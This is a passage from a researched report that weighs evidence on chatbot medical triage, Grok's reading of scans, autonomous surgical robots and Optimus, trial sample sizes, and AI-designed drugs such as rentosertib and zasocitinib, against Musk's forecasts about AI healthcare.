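Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that such details greatly affect the results. They gave the basic version of the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, 17 per cent of the models' responses to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases under-triaged the patient. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50 per cent. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, it was 21 per cent.

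The free answers that counted as errors mostly told patients to get medical care the same day, and often to go to an emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. The scale had no level for same-day care, so the graders classified this advice as 24 to 48 hours. A doctor on the team also doubted that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency.

So 52 per cent is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and the asthma errors still look worrying. The patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and the usual advice is to get emergency help if an inhaler isn't working. Advice that depends on a blood sugar reading also requires the patient to take the reading and act on it, and the Oxford participants often failed to use good advice.

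The prompt is a less likely explanation for the study's findings about suicide. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old patient mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal test results. Both versions asked for the same kind of answer, and normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person safe. OpenAI has changed its models since January, so it may have fixed this fault.

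### How newer models do

Several teams have since tested whether other models recognise emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5's rate of 8 per cent is much more reassuring than the 52 per cent in Mount Sinai's study, but the two studies used different cases, so the lower rates don't prove that the models have improved.

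In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89 per cent of the time and were best at recognising emergencies. But half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50 per cent.

Users can't rely on a chatbot to tell them when it might be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence, and 96 per cent of the ratings were "high". They judged 23 psychiatric emergencies to be less urgent than they were, and rated their confidence "high" every time.

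All of these tests used written cases or questions, so they can't show whether newer models have solved the problem in the Oxford study, where the models did much better alone than when people used them.

### Musk's invitation to upload scans

On 29 October 2024 Musk invited users of X to submit X-rays and other scans to Grok, his own company's chatbot, which he called "already quite accurate". The post had 39.3 million views within a day, according to *Elon Musk invites submission of medical images to xAI's Grok*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. He repeated the invitation on 3 January 2026 with the words "Try it!". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges Everyone to 'Try' Grok* quotes him as saying he had "not seen it be wrong yet".

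Doctors who replied to Musk's posts had seen Grok make mistakes. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X* that Grok mistook a "textbook case" of tuberculosis for a spinal problem, and a mammogram of a harmless breast cyst for an image of testicles. The Star's *Elon Musk asked people to upload their health data. X users obliged* (2024) reports another case, in which Grok identified a broken collarbone as a dislocated shoulder.

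Other users praised Grok, and Musk said it had saved a man in Norway by finding a problem his doctors had missed. These stories don't show how often Grok is right, because people post the results that surprise them. Musk submitted his own MRI scan and said that neither his doctors nor Grok found anything. That doesn't show Grok is accurate either, because a program that called every scan normal would have given the same answer.

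A May 2025 study that Rogelberg describes is better evidence. On 35,711 brain-scan images, Grok detected abnormalities better than Gemini and GPT-4o did, though all three had limitations. Laura Heacock, a radiologist at New York University, said that AI systems built for medical images still did better than chatbots. Grok has changed since then, so Musk's claim about its accuracy may be closer to the truth now than in 2024.

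Sharing medical information with AI also raises a privacy problem. HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not what people post on social media. Scans often have the patient's name printed on the image. Musk said in 2024 that Grok would learn from the images, whereas OpenAI says it won't train its models on connected records. Bradley Malin, who studies medical data at Vanderbilt University, told The Star that "you don't exactly know what Grok is going to do with it". Some people may reasonably accept that risk to improve the technology, or because they need an answer and have nobody else to ask.

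### Stories of harm and rescue

Many of the best-known reports of harm from chatbots describe single cases. In 2025 American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. Fortune (2026) reports that seven lawsuits in California allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological harm, though these allegations are weaker evidence than the doctors' report.

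The most striking benefits are single cases too. One is Musk's Norwegian. Another, from a news story cited by Bean and colleagues, is a child with chronic pain whose cause ChatGPT found after 17 doctors had failed. With 300 million users a week, something that happens to one user in a million will happen 300 times a week. So we should expect dramatic stories of both kinds, whether or not chatbots do more good than harm overall.

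Surveys cover many more people but rely on respondents' own judgement. In Gallup's survey, 22 per cent said AI had helped them identify a health concern sooner, according to FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*. Some may be right, but others may have worried earlier about something that would have gone away on its own.

Some evidence from real patients is reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies of AI tools that sort patients by urgency. The tools rated between 2 and 17 per cent of cases as less urgent than they were, and no study reported serious harm. But these were specialised tools, some studies were small, and rare harms are easy to miss.

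### Compared with what?

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that chatbots' advice is "substantially better than nothing". He is probably right, though the Oxford study couldn't test this because its comparison group could use the web, including the NHS's free medical advice. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School recommends using chatbots before or after seeing a doctor, but discourages using them to judge an emergency.

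The effect of a chatbot's advice in an emergency depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose a chatbot recognises 80 of every 100 emergencies and everyone follows its advice. If those 100 people would otherwise have stayed at home, it does a lot of good by sending 80 of them to hospital. If they would otherwise have gone to hospital, it does serious harm by keeping 20 of them at home.

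Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, estimate from Gallup's survey that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit to a health provider after using AI. Some avoided an unnecessary visit and others may have missed treatment they needed, but we can't tell from the survey how many are in each group.

About 70 per cent of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital, according to DHInsights. A parent with a feverish child at two in the morning may otherwise have to wait until the clinic opens or drive to an emergency department. A good chatbot could help by recognising that the child needs emergency care now, or by explaining why it is safe to wait.

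Chatbots may be most useful in poor countries, where many people have no doctor, but the Oxford participants were all English-speaking adults in the UK. They could choose an ambulance or an urgent appointment because those services existed. In a village with no clinic, people may be unable to follow even correct advice.

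## How close are robots to performing surgery?

Robots can already carry out a few planned steps of surgery by themselves, such as reshaping a cornea or drilling a jaw for a dental implant. In 2026 a robot removed the appendixes of live rabbits, with a surgeon telling it when to start each stage. But most of the evidence on autonomous surgery, in which the machine decides on and makes the movements itself, still comes from work that precedes human trials, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*, an October 2026 review. Musk's second premise, that machines will have hands good enough to carry out treatment, could well come true, but his expected date, the end of 2028, looks much too early.

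### Robots that surgeons steer

Almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), but a surgeon controls every movement. Surgeons used the best-known of these robots, the da Vinci, for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified picture from a camera inside the patient and moves two hand controls. The robot's arms copy those movements on a smaller scale with thin instruments inserted through small cuts.

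Researchers often grade surgical robots on a scale like the one for self-driving cars. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* describes the scale as running from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). A level 1 robot assists, for instance by steadying the surgeon's movements. A level 2 robot carries out a task the surgeon has chosen, such as a row of stitches. A level 3 robot proposes plans for the surgeon to approve, and a level 4 robot makes its own decisions while a surgeon supervises.

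*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, while *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts surgical robots at level 1. They may only disagree about whether filtering out a surgeon's tremor counts as assistance. Musk's forecast requires level 5, or perhaps level 4 with one surgeon supervising many robots, because a robot that occupies a surgeon full-time doesn't relieve the shortage of surgeons. The scale measures how independently a robot operates, not how well, so a robot could reach level 5 and still be bad at surgery.

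### Why a cornea is easier than a gallbladder

LASIK, Musk's own example of automation that works, corrects eyesight by reshaping the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Instruments measure the eye beforehand, and software calculates how much tissue to remove at each point. The surgeon lifts a thin flap, and a laser removes the tissue underneath in pulses, usually in less than a minute. A tracker follows the eye, and the laser adjusts its aim or stops if the eye moves too far. No surgeon could remove the tissue as precisely by hand, so Musk is right that a machine already outperforms the best surgeons at this part of the operation.

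That part is unusually easy to automate because the target is in plain view and hardly changes shape, the plan is complete before the laser fires, and the laser performs only one task. The surgeon still decides whether the patient is suitable and puts the flap back afterwards.

Bone has some of the same advantages. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that uses a scan to choose the position, angle and depth of each implant. It then drills the bone and places the implants itself, using an infrared camera to follow small movements of the patient's head. A jawbone doesn't change shape when a drill touches it, so the scan stays accurate throughout.

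A gallbladder stretches when an instrument pulls on it, and it moves with every breath. Blood can cover the artery the robot needs to close. The robot therefore has to keep revising its plan, and some mistakes, such as cutting the wrong duct, are very hard to repair. Chest surgery may be even harder. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that breathing, shifting organs and nearby major blood vessels will delay autonomous robots there.

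### Eight gallbladders at Johns Hopkins

The most impressive result on soft tissue so far comes from a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their AI system succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders they tested it on, without human correction. The system, called the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), controls a da Vinci robot.

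The system learned by imitation. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the team recorded about 17 hours of people steering the robot through 17 steps on tissue from 34 pigs. Annotators labelled each step and correction in words. People also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover, according to the team's *SRT-H* (2025) web page.

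SRT-H uses two models. Every three seconds, the first uses recent camera images to produce an instruction such as "grab gallbladder" or, if something has gone wrong, "move right arm to the right". The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. In one test, the clip applier was about to close on two tubes, and the first model redirected it to the correct one.

The 17 steps cover a short but dangerous part of gallbladder removal. The robot held the gallbladder, clipped the duct and artery that connect it to the rest of the body, and cut both. This took just over five minutes, according to Mezha's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years*. In a separate comparison without actual clipping or cutting, SRT-H moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41 per cent longer. The extra time would matter little to a patient who would otherwise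 wait months for an operation.

The experiment left out opening the abdomen and freeing the gallbladder from the liver. People also loaded the clips and changed the robot's tools, as a nurse normally would. Above all, the gallbladders came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and a badly placed clip could not kill anyone. The system still performed well when the team used red dye in place of blood, but the dye did not keep flowing as blood does from a cut artery.

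Eight successes in a row are also too few to show that the robot rarely fails. A robot that failed one operation in four would still have about a 10 per cent chance of completing eight without a failure (0.75⁸). The result shows that a robot can learn this part of the operation, but a hospital would need to know how often it fails.

### Operations on living animals

Robots had operated on living animals well before SRT-H. In 2016 the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) joined sections of pig intestine under supervision, and it stitched more consistently than surgeons did by hand. But people had first marked the tissue with fluorescent tags for it to follow. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington, said that surgeons often join intestine with staplers, which take seconds.

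The 2026 rabbit operations needed no such tags. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits. They used the recordings to train a model that controlled two robot arms, then had it try to remove the appendix from four other live rabbits, cutting with an electrically powered instrument. It completed the operation in three of them.

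The surgeon had to tell the robot which stage of the operation it was in, because the software meant to detect this failed with the camera in the operating room. Yee and colleagues therefore do not claim full autonomy. They also found that training the model on dead rabbits first made no difference to its decisions in live ones, so SRT-H's perfect record may not carry over to a living patient.

Stitching seems to be harder than clipping. Nelson and colleagues, including some of the SRT-H researchers, tested whether four AI models could pick up a needle, pass it through a silicone pad and tie a knot. Their own model, GR00T-H, completed 5 of 20 attempts, and the other three completed none.

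On pork belly, GR00T-H succeeded 64 per cent of the time on average across the 29 steps of a full suture, each tested separately. It tied knots perfectly but cut the thread in only two of ten attempts at one step and three of ten at another. If those rates held in a continuous operation with no second tries, it would fail at least one of the two cuts 94 times out of 100. A surgeon does many such steps in an hour, so a robot needs to be very reliable at each one or good at noticing and repairing its mistakes. SRT-H's ability to recover from mistakes may matter more than its perfect score.

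### Humanoids in the operating room

None of these robots looks like Optimus. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to Musk's picture of a humanoid surgeon, an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which a humanoid removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. A person steered the robot throughout, although ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) could give the impression that it operated by itself.

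The humanoid was a Unitree G1, an inexpensive commercial model. The team fixed the surgical instruments to its wrists, so it did not use its fingers. In keyhole surgery, each instrument has to pivot at the small hole where it enters the body, or it will pull on the wound. The da Vinci's arms have this pivot built in, but the humanoid had to find the hole with a camera and calculate how to move its arms to keep the pivot there.

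In laboratory tests, the tip of the instrument stayed within about 1.3 millimetres of a straight line, close to the roughly 1 millimetre that surgical robots achieve. When it traced a circle 8 centimetres across, it was off by about 10 millimetres, which would be dangerous near an artery. Much of the error came from having to measure the instruments by hand, so better measurements should help. Surgeons and novices moving rubber rings between pegs made about as few errors with the humanoid robot as with a research version of the da Vinci, and fewer than with hand-held instruments.

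A humanoid could use ordinary instruments in an ordinary operating room and do other jobs between operations. But it would need much better control to be a good surgeon, and it isn't clear that keyhole surgery requires a humanoid.

The AI that controls general-purpose robots is improving quickly at simpler work. Nelson and colleagues describe models that use knowledge learned from the web to control a robot, which gives some support to Musk's view that progress in AI will carry over to robots. But in a suturing test they cite, several of these general models did worse than one trained only on recordings of suturing. GR00T-H, which also started as a general model, completed sutures only after further training on a large collection of surgical recordings. Skill at everyday tasks may therefore not predict skill at surgery well.

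### Optimus so far

Musk showed the first Optimus prototypes in 2022 and suggested that production models could be available in 2023, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*. In 2024 he expected to sell the robots in 2026. By October 2026 he was telling investors that deliveries outside Tesla would start around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*), which was still about a year away, as his 2022 estimate had been.

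Musk has come closer to meeting his schedule for the factory. In October 2025 he said that Tesla would start building a production line for a million Optimus robots a year in 2026, and a year later the company had installed most of it. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report in The Information that output rose from a few dozen a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Tesla called this an "Early Ramp" in its October update and gave no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

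Tesla uses most of these robots for testing, training and collecting data. A few work in supervised areas of its factories, on tasks that engineers have programmed in advance. The version Tesla plans to sell is different and still has to pass stricter durability tests.

On the October call, Musk said that Tesla still had to solve problems with the AI, mechanical design and reliability, including making sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. He agreed with one of his engineers that the hand was the main difficulty. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate things but tough enough for constant use, and they can't heal as skin does. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. That could help a great deal with the AI, although surgery is hard to practise in a warehouse.

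Optimus's public appearances are weak evidence of what it can do alone. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of the robots that served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors at a Tesla event in 2024. Tesla had not advertised the human control, but one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it.

In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus robot handing out water bottles in Miami raised both hands to its head and fell over backwards. Some viewers thought it was copying a remote operator taking off a headset, but Tesla did not explain what had happened. Musk has said that AI alone controlled an Optimus that performed kung fu at a film premiere that autumn. If so, the robot has good balance, but surgery mostly requires other abilities, such as feeling how firmly a stitch is holding.

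Optimus could still be useful in medicine if it were remotely controlled, since surgeons steer the da Vinci too. A surgeon in a city could perhaps use an Optimus to operate on a patient in a distant town. But each operation would still take up a surgeon's time, and Musk's argument depends on ending the shortage of surgeons.

### Caplan's objections

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that Musk's three-year forecast was "not credible". He expects robot doctors to come, but not to be widespread for many years.

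He pointed out that robotic surgery has progressed slowly, for example in prostate operations. That is true of robots that surgeons steer, but research on robots that learn to operate by themselves has sped up a great deal. For more than a decade, the main public collection of surgical robot recordings contained about three hours of demonstrations. *ImitateCholec*, the collection behind SRT-H, has about 20 hours, and the one that Nelson and colleagues released in April 2026 has 780. Researchers also went from clipping dead pigs' gallbladders to removing live rabbits' appendixes in about 16 months.

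Still, only three of the 780 hours come from living animals, although 499 come from operations on people. Caplan's main point was about the range of surgery. Musk spoke of the best surgeons without naming a speciality, and robots are unlikely to overtake them in heart, brain, bone and children's surgery all within three years.

Caplan also said that people's bodies vary too much "to permit accurate programming". This objection is partly out of date, because nobody programmed SRT-H's movements one by one. Variation still causes trouble, but much less than it used to. When Nelson and colleagues tested their model with a wound shape and lighting that were not in its training data, its average success on parts of the suturing task was 54 per cent, compared with about 73 per cent under familiar conditions. An older type of model fell from about 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

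He thinks some surgery "borders on art", such as plastic surgery and the repair of burns and injuries. If he means that surgeons can't write down rules for it, a system that learns from examples may not need rules. But it would need many examples, and no two crushed hands are quite alike. A rebuilt face is also hard to score, because the result depends partly on whether the patient likes it.

Caplan's comparison with driving works less well. He said robots still can't drive taxis or delivery trucks safely through city streets, but Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Its published data show fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. Still, Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020, 11 years after Google began the project, so the example supports his caution about dates.

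A car in trouble can also wait at the kerb for help, which a patient with a bleeding artery can't do. Modern Robotics reports that Tesla's staff currently move its driverless Cybercabs remotely when the cars get stuck.

### How many patients would it take to prove it?

Better software would do least to answer Caplan's remaining objection, that it will take years to compare robots' results with surgeons'. Suppose that surgeons cause a serious complication in 2 per cent of operations of some kind and that a robot really does halve this to 1 per cent. To show it, researchers would need a randomised trial. They usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of patients needed in each group is then approximately:

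(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The first two numbers come from the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. The middle bracket measures how much chance variation to expect, and the last is the difference the trial is designed to detect. With 2,300 patients in each group, researchers would expect about 46 complications with surgeons and 23 with robots. With only 100 in each group, they would expect two and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

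Trials must be much larger to detect differences in rarer outcomes such as death. Showing that a robot cuts deaths from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take about 23,500 patients in each group. The best surgeons tend to have fewer complications than average ones, so it would take more patients to show that a robot beats them.

If 100 hospitals each enrolled one patient a week, they could recruit 4,600 patients in 46 weeks. But the hospitals would first need working robots, and smaller trials would have to show that the robots were safe enough to use. Researchers would then have to wait for the results, perhaps for two years after an operation like Musk's on his neck. If the hospitals received capable robots on the last day of 2027, a year before his deadline, this trial alone would run until late 2030.

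A bigger improvement would be much easier to prove. If surgeons in some hospital had a complication rate of 10 per cent and a robot had one of 2 per cent, a trial would need only about 135 patients in each group to show the difference. Researchers may therefore be able to show that robots are better than surgeons with high complication rates long before they can show that robots are better than the surgeons a billionaire would choose.

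## Has AI produced new treatments?

By December 2026 AI had helped design several promising drugs, but all were still in trials or waiting for approval. The clearest success so far is a new use for an old arthritis drug. In 2020 AI software helped researchers identify it as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and it went on to save patients' lives.

New treatments matter to Musk's claim because money can't buy a cure that doesn't exist. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs, for unknown reasons, until the patient can't get enough oxygen. Patients survive for an average of three to four years after diagnosis, and current drugs slow the damage without stopping it, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. A lung transplant helps some people, but donor lungs are scarce. Otherwise, a billionaire with IPF has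 the same few drugs as anyone with good insurance. If a pill cured the disease and everyone could get it, every patient would have better care for IPF than Musk could buy in 2026, without needing a robot. His December statement that superintelligence could deal with almost all diseases depends on discoveries like this.

### Where AI has saved time

To develop a drug, researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. Then they look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, and test it in cells and animals. In Phase I trials they give it to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to check that it is safe. In Phase II trials they look for signs that it works in patients and try to find the right dose. In Phase III trials they test it on hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then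 decides whether to approve it. The process usually takes 10 to 15 years, including a median of 8.3 years for the clinical phase, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*.

AI has saved time mainly before clinical trials begin. Companies typically take two and a half to four years to get from the start of a project to a molecule worth developing. Insilico Medicine, a drug company listed in Hong Kong, took 12 to 18 months for each of 22 molecules, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. That saves one to three years.

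IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials took longer in 2025 than in 2024, and that the gaps between trials grew by three months. These figures cover the whole industry, including many drugs developed without AI, so they don't rule out that AI can make trials faster. But any speedup from AI is not yet large enough to show in the totals.

### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best example of a drug that came from AI. AI helped choose its target and design the molecule. One of Insilico's systems searched biological data, research papers and grant applications for proteins that might drive the disease, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. Scientists had studied TNIK for years as a target for cancer drugs, but nobody had tested a drug against it for fibrosis. A second system then generated molecules to fit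 a pocket in the enzyme. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that the work took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing a molecule. A Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers found no serious safety problem.

Insilico then tested the drug on 71 patients in China for 12 weeks, randomly assigning 17 to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which is usually two to three litres in people with IPF. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20.3, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*. Side effects were about equally common in every group, and few were serious. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*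 lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rarer ones.

An increase is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse, but it could still be due to chance. Based on the uncertainty ranges Insilico published for each group, the true effect of the highest dose could be anything from slightly worse than placebo to about 240 millilitres better. Lung capacity is also hard to measure consistently. Two patients had readings that differed by more than 600 millilitres before they had taken anything. The trial also tested three doses, which gave three chances for one of them to look good by luck.

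Two other results make chance a less likely explanation. Patients did better on higher doses, as Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reports, and a blood protein linked to scarring fell most in the patients whose lungs improved most. But 12 weeks is too short to learn whether the drug helps people live longer.

Promising results at this stage often fade. Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, tested REC-994 as a treatment for clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. The clusters shrank in 50 per cent of patients on the high dose and 28 per cent on placebo, but Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). The review *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision to limited efficacy.

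In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a Phase III trial, which is to enrol about 320 people and treat them for 52 weeks. The earlier trial took nine months to recruit 71 patients. At that rate, recruiting 320 would take more than three years, though Insilico may well recruit from more hospitals this time.

### The drugs closest to approval

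Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further ahead. In a Phase III trial, 36.5 per cent of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent of those taking deucravacitinib, an existing pill (Stein Gold, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). The FDA is reviewing zasocitinib and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

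Two American companies, Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, designed zasocitinib before the Japanese company Takeda bought it. They used Schrödinger's software, which relies largely on physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will stick to a protein, with machine learning to help search through the candidates. They didn't need AI to find the target, because deucravacitinib acts on the same protein. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some headlines will probably call it the first AI-designed drug, which would overstate AI's role. Zasocitinib also supports Musk's argument less than a cure for IPF would, because injected drugs already clear the skin of many people with psoriasis, and a rich patient can easily get them.

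Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, used AI to engineer GB-0895, a long-lasting antibody for severe asthma. In December 2025 the company began the first of two Phase III trials, which together are to enrol about 1,600 patients. Insilico describes its own trial as the first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI, but Generate's trial began nine months earlier and has a good claim to be the first. GB-0895 also acts on a target that scientists already knew.

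Isomorphic Labs has the most money but the fewest results in patients. It grew out of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, and Demis Hassabis runs both companies. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described good results from laboratory work on cancer and immune diseases, and said the money would help move its first drugs "towards clinical trials". Hassabis first expected trials by the end of 2025, and later by the end of 2026.

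No drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval by the end of July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, which notes that the FDA doesn't record whether companies used AI. AI has, however, helped find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a British company, used software that maps connections between drugs, proteins and diseases to identify baricitinib, which doctors already prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. In a British trial of 8,156 hospital patients with COVID-19, 12 per cent of those assigned to baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The FDA approved it for this use in 2022.

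That is a real benefit, and it came quickly because other companies had already made the drug and shown that it was reasonably safe. BenevolentAI's own drug, an ointment for eczema, did not relieve patients' itching or inflammation in a 2023 trial.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Drugs from companies built around AI seem to do better than usual in Phase I trials, but there is little sign yet that they do better in Phase II. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group found that 21 of the 24 such drugs that had finished Phase I succeeded (about 87 per cent), as did four of the ten that had finished Phase II (40 per cent), according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The usual rates are about 52 per cent in Phase I and 29 per cent in Phase II, according to *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction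 and Lead Optimization*, though other estimates for Phase II are closer to 40 per cent.

Ten drugs are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if they were typical, four successes out of ten would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. There were still few Phase II results two years later. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count of 117 drugs that AI had helped to develop, of which 60 had finished Phase I and eight Phase II.

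A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-assisted drugs succeeded in Phase I 75 per cent of the time, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. In Phase II the AI-assisted drugs did no better, and too few had finished Phase III to compare.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps the patient, which depends on biology that scientists often don't understand. Bender and colleagues, whose argument appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, are sceptical even about Phase I. They point out that most AI projects have worked on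 well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

About 8.1 per cent of drugs that enter trials usually reach approval. If the Phase I advantage is real and nothing else changes, raising the Phase I success rate from 52 to 87.5 per cent would increase that to about 13.6 per cent, or from roughly one drug in 12 to one in seven. That would be valuable to drug companies, but it is far from curing almost everything.

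However, this record mostly reflects older AI. Insilico designed rentosertib before ChatGPT existed, and a drug designed from scratch by late-2026 models will not have Phase II results for years. If those models are much better at biology, other evidence will show the improvement before trial results do.

### How fast could AI cure disease?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best-known case for rapid progress, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of advances in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He imagined millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners, which would plan experiments and invent new methods as well as analyse data. He argued that a fairly small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that with far more intelligence such discoveries could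 come perhaps ten times faster.

The main objection is that researchers still have to find patients, treat them and wait for the results, however clever the drug's designer was. Amodei expected this objection and replied that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only a little, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit.

He has a good point, because a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect a drug's effect if that effect is twice as large. Doctors did not need thousands of patients to see that penicillin worked. But smaller trials will be possible only once AI can find much better drugs, and the Phase II results so far give no sign that it can.

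Some of the delay has little to do with biology. The last patient in the rentosertib trial finished in August 2024, and the first patient in the next trial started about two years later. Insilico had needed only 18 months to find the target and design the molecule. AI could help to analyse results and write applications, but companies also have to raise money and agree plans with regulators. Companies developing COVID-19 vaccines overlapped their trial phases while governments carried much of the financial risk, and the vaccines were in use within a year.

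AI could also speed up recruitment, which the IQVIA Institute has called the largest opportunity to shorten trials. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI for early-phase clinical trials*, an AI system that matched patients to trials cut screening time by 43 per cent in one study, but was less accurate in a later test in real hospitals.

Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring an early sign of benefit, such as a protein in the blood, instead of counting deaths. AI might find more of these signs. But a drug can improve the sign and still harm the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial showed that the drugs were killing some patients.

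Rare side effects are a harder problem. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, researchers would have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A superintelligence might eventually predict such harm from a simulation of the body, but regulators would need a lot of evidence from real patients before they trusted its predictions. For a fatal disease with no treatment, they could reasonably accept more risk and approve a drug sooner.

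Musk expects superintelligence at the start of 2030, and his five-year forecast of better care for everyone ends in early 2031. If superintelligence designed a cure for IPF on its first day and the clinical phase took the usual 8.3 years, patients would get the drug in 2038. If that phase took half as long, they would get it in 2034. Any new cure that arrives by early 2031 will probably be a drug that is already in trials, or one that works so well that a short trial is enough.

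## Would this care reach everyone?

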